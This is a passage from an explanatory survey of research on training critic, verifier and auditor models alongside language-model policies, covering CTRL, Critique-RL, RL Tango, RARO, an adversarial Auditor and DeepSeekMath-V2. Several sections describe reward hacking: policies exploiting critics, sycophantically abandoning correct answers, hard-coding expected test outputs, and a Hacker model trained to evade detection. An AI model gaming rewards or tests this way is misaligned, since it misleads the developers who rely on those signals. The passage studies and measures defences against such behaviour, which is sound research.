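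A critic trained alongside the policy can learn from the policy's latest answers, including those that exploit the critic's weaknesses. But it needs its own training signal, and its standard may shift as it learns. If the same answer scores 0.8 early in training and 0.4 later, the reward curve no longer shows whether the policy is improving. The critic may also come to approve a mistake that the policy keeps making, so that the reward stays high while the answers get worse. Whether joint training works therefore depends heavily on what the critic learns from.

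### Rewarding advice that works

One way to test a critique is to see whether it leads to a better answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic for programming on this basis. Their method, CTRL, never updates the model that writes the programs, which they call the generator:

1. The generator writes a program.
2. The critic writes several critiques of it, each with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
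3. The generator revises the program once for each critique.
4. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes all the unit tests and 0 if not, and GRPO compares the critiques with each other.

Before this, the critic is trained by imitation. The untrained model writes critiques while seeing the test results, and the critic learns to write similar ones without seeing them. In the experiments, both models started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The table shows results after one revision on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The last column shows how well the critic's verdicts separate passing programs from failing ones.

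| Critic | Problems solved | Wrong programs made right | Right programs made wrong | Verdicts (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | | | |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.19 |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.55 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.10 |

With GPT-4o as the critic, the share of problems solved rose only to 10.67%. The trained critic also helped when GPT-4o was the generator, raising the share solved from 20.61% to 23.03%. But on a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic's advice (35.36%) than with the trained critic's (33.39%).

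Reinforcement learning made the advice much better but barely improved the verdicts. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found the same weakness in mathematics and looked for its cause. They tried three rewards that depend only on whether the generator's original and revised answers are right:

| Original and revised answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
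| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Rewards 1 and 2 produced critics that were too cautious, preserving right answers but correcting few wrong ones. The two rewards differ only by the score of the original answer, which the critique cannot change, so they give the same expected update. Reward 3 produced a critic that was too aggressive, correcting more wrong answers but also making more right ones wrong.

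A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a critic can't tell whether a particular answer is right but has learned that 70% of answers are. Suppose also that when it advises a change, the generator corrects 30% of the wrong answers and makes half of the right ones wrong. Under reward 1, the critic averages 0.70 by always advising no change and 0.44 by always advising a change. Under reward 3, the averages are 0.14 and 0.16. Such a critic therefore does best by always advising no change under reward 1 and always advising a change under reward 3. A critic that could tell right from wrong would average more under both rewards (0.79 and 0.23), but it can learn this only from the results of the generator's revisions, which also depend on other things. Xi and colleagues found that each reward improved the critic's judgement of either right or wrong answers and worsened its judgement of the other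 kind.

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 whenever its verdict on the original answer agrees with the answer key. In the second, it gets 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its verdict was right, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the first-stage critic.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and critic, the method raised accuracy over using no critic by an average of 9.02 percentage points on three tests similar to the training data and 5.70 points on two others. It beat a critic trained by CTRL's method by 3.90 and 2.45 points, respectively. The improvement over CTRL was larger for the critic's verdicts, with 85.20% correct on MATH compared with 71.42% for CTRL.

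Neither CTRL nor Critique-RL trained the generator, so their experiments show that a critic can learn from checkable results, but not that its feedback stays useful while the policy is also being trained.

### Training both models in turn

*RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy and critic together. The policy starts as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the critic as Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. The critic first trains alone for 40 steps, then gets one update for every three policy updates.

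The critic writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole answer. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. It is given no labels for individual steps. The hope is that a critic has to judge the steps well to reach the right verdict reliably.

*RL Tango* computes the policy's advantage as a weighted average of two advantages, one from the answer key and one from the critic's step judgements. The second is calculated the same way as the global step reward, which led Rahman and colleagues' policy to merge its whole solution into one step. With GRPO, the second advantage's weight starts at 0.1, half the weight Rahman and colleagues used, and decays to 0.001 to limit reward hacking later in training. The small, decaying weight should also weaken the incentive to merge steps.

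Early in training, most of the policy's answers were wrong, so the critic learned to label every answer incorrect. Zha and colleagues fixed this by weighting right and wrong answers in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency, so that the rarer kind counts more. If 16 of 256 answers are right, each right answer counts about 3.9 times as much as each wrong one.

After 200 policy updates, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone. On four tests outside mathematics, the average was 61.1%, compared with 57.6% for GRPO. The policy matched GRPO's final accuracy on MATH-500 after only 60 updates, though this count excludes the computation used to run and train the critic. The number of AIME 2025 problems solved doubled, but only from three to six.

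These comparisons don't separate the benefit of having a critic from the benefit of training it. Zha and colleagues tested this more directly in a smaller experiment. They used two 1.5-billion-parameter models, a policy and a critic, on a puzzle that asks for the last letter of each word in a list, where code can check every step. When they froze the critic, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps and finished below ordinary GRPO. When they froze the policy instead, the critic improved at first and then levelled off. Training both gave the best policy and the best critic.

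The frozen critic in this experiment was inaccurate from the start, so the result shows that a bad critic does harm and that training the critic can fix this. Testing whether a critic must keep learning would require another run that trains the critic to high accuracy, then freezes it while the policy continues training.

### Telling the policy from an expert

Many tasks have no answer key but do have good examples written by people. For such tasks, *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method in which the critic learns to distinguish the policy's answers from expert ones, while the policy learns to write answers that the critic mistakes for expert ones. The same language model serves as both critic and policy, with different prompts.

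In the simplest version, the critic sees a single answer and guesses who wrote it. It earns 1 for a right guess, and the policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for an expert's. If half the answers come from each source, the best possible critic believes that answer $a$ is an expert's with probability

$$P(\text{expert}\mid a)=\frac{p_E(a)}{p_E(a)+p_\pi(a)}$$

where $p_E(a)$ and $p_\pi(a)$ are the probabilities that the expert and the policy write that answer. An answer that the expert gives 4% of the time and the policy 1% of the time gets 0.8, which encourages the policy to write it more often. Once the policy also gives it 4% of the time, the value is 0.5. If the policy matches the expert everywhere, every answer gets 0.5 and the critic can only guess. The policy then receives 1 or 0 at random, and training follows the noise.

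Cai and colleagues made two changes. The critic now compares an expert answer with a policy answer to the same question and tries to pick the expert's, and it can also declare a tie. In the mathematical tasks, a tie earned the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. A critic with a 50% chance of being right expects 0.5 from guessing, so it does better to declare a tie, while one with an 80% chance does better to choose. When all the answers in a group tie with the expert's, they all earn 0.6, so their advantages are zero. The policy then learns nothing from that group, but it also isn't trained on random rewards.

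In one run, the critic's rate of declaring ties settled at about 70%. On DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with the tie option and 38.6% without it. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues saw clear drift between critic and policy when they removed the store of old answers that normally supplies half the critic's training examples. The policy began to cycle through tricks, returning to old ones after the critic had forgotten them. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic output a tie every time, and accuracy was 35.4%. A critic trained only on the newest answers could therefore lose its ability to detect earlier exploits, a risk that a frozen critic does not have.

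A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO scored 57.5% on DeepMath. The best other method without a checking rule scored 49.3%, and ordinary training with a verifiable reward scored 66.2%. The expert answers for this task were just the correct final answers, so the critic was still given the answer key, though in another form. Poetry is a better test of the intended use, and there GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to the human original in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% after the best alternative training. The policy's and critic's rewards both oscillated during the poetry run, and Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different stages of training.

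Such a critic may also fail to learn to judge quality, because it is rewarded for recognising the expert's output, and a stylistic habit may identify that output as reliably as quality does.

### An auditor for a frozen reward model

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and train a second model to recognise when the policy is exploiting it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reward model trained on human preferences. A language model called the Hacker learns to earn high rewards while avoiding detection. A small classifier called the Auditor learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred, using the reward model's internal activations.

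The Auditor keeps a store of exploits that it previously missed, for the same reason that RARO keeps old answers. Once the Hacker is no longer needed, the Auditor stays frozen and reduces the rewards of a new policy:

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score and $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. In a test on 1,000 answers with similarly high rewards, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with $A$ = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with $A$ = 0.21 keeps 4%.

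The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of exploit. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected output.

| Training | Sycophancy | Length of summaries (tokens) | Gaming of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
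| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor lowered helpfulness slightly, to 78.6 from 79.2 for PPO, and slightly raised the share of programming problems solved. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every answer during training. But the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so the policy might learn to evade it too. They reply that the Auditor has already faced a Hacker built to evade it.

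That preparation covers only the kinds of exploit the Hacker found. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at spotting exploits based on length, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and test gaming was weaker, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### One model in both roles

*Stepwise Think-Critique* trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters to critique and mark each of its own reasoning steps. The model first learns by imitating critiques written by GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, its critiques receive a reward of 1 if the mark on the final answer agrees with the answer key and 0 if not.

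The training code applies this reward only to critique tokens. Otherwise, the model could earn it by writing an obviously wrong answer and marking it wrong. For about half of training, the code alternates every 40 steps between rewarding the reasoning and rewarding the critiques, because the two objectives can produce conflicting updates to the shared parameters.

| Training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
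|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-5's critiques | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning, without the critique reward | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning, with the critique reward | 89.8% | 42.6% |

The critique reward doubled the share of wrong answers that the model caught, but the model still approved more than half of the wrong answers. In one case it converted 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million, then confirmed the conversion in its critique. A model that has learned a false fact can use that fact both to write an answer and to check the answer. Writing critiques didn't improve the answers either, as the finished model solved 48.4% of problems with critiques and 48.5% without.

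The researchers looked for reward hacking and found none, but the design gave little opportunity for it because the reward for reasoning in the main runs depended on the answer key, not the critic's marks. Without an answer key, the reward would have to depend on the model's own verdict, and most of this model's wrong answers would have earned full reward. Training the critic to agree with the policy would make this worse, and could fail in the same way as Rahman and colleagues' majority-vote reward.

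Using separate models for the policy and critic doesn't guarantee different blind spots, since they may share training data or come from the same family, but it allows the choice of a critic that errs differently. In RARO, using one model for both did no measurable harm (41.3%, compared with 39.4% for two models), but there the expert's answers corrected the model's errors.

### Checking whether the reported faults are real

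Mathematical proofs have no final number to check against an answer key, and a critic rewarded for finding faults may invent them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained both to write proofs and to verify them. This is a change for DeepSeek, which had earlier avoided learned reward models when training on reasoning.

To catch faults that the verifier invents, DeepSeek uses meta-verification, a further check on the verifier's findings. The training alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proof writer, which also learns to find and fix faults in its own proofs before submitting them. As the proofs get harder to check, DeepSeek uses more computation to verify each one, and the results become new training labels for the verifier without human annotation. The verifier can then learn to make better single checks from the results of much more thorough ones.

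Extra checks help only if meta-verification can dismiss the false alarms they add. Suppose one check has a 20% chance of finding a real gap in a proof. Sixteen independent checks will find it at least once 97% of the time. But if each check also has a 10% chance of reporting a fault in a sound proof, 16 checks will raise at least one false alarm for 81% of sound proofs. More checks will not reveal a gap that the verifier misses every time, and neither will a meta-verifier that examines only reported faults.

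### Where outside truth enters

Each method needs some information that neither the policy nor the critic produced.

| Method | Source of outside truth | Does the policy learn too? |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Unit tests on the revised program | No |
| Critique-RL | Answer key, for original and revised answers | No |
| *RL Tango* | Answer key | Yes, in turn with the critic |
| RARO | Expert answers | Yes, as the same model |
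| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Human preferences | Yes, after the Auditor is frozen |
| *Stepwise Think-Critique* | Answer key | Yes, as the same model |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | No human labels for the later, harder proofs | Yes, in turn with the verifier |

Joint training has worked most clearly on tasks with an answer key, where developers could have used a verifiable reward alone. *RL Tango* uses the key to train the critic and to compute most of the policy's advantage, which limits the harm a faulty critic can do. Without a key, more of the reward depends on the critic, and the critic's own training signal is weaker. Expert answers provide examples of good work but don't identify the errors in other answers, and human preferences contain biases that a policy can exploit.

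A critic might instead learn on tasks with an answer key and then judge tasks without one. Some evidence suggests that judgement carries over. Xie and colleagues trained their critic only on programming, yet it picked the better of two answers 64.3% of the time on JudgeBench, which also covers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general model, had a comparable score. But JudgeBench uses a fixed set of answers, and policies have exploited many critics that had done well on fixed sets. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy against their critic on any task.
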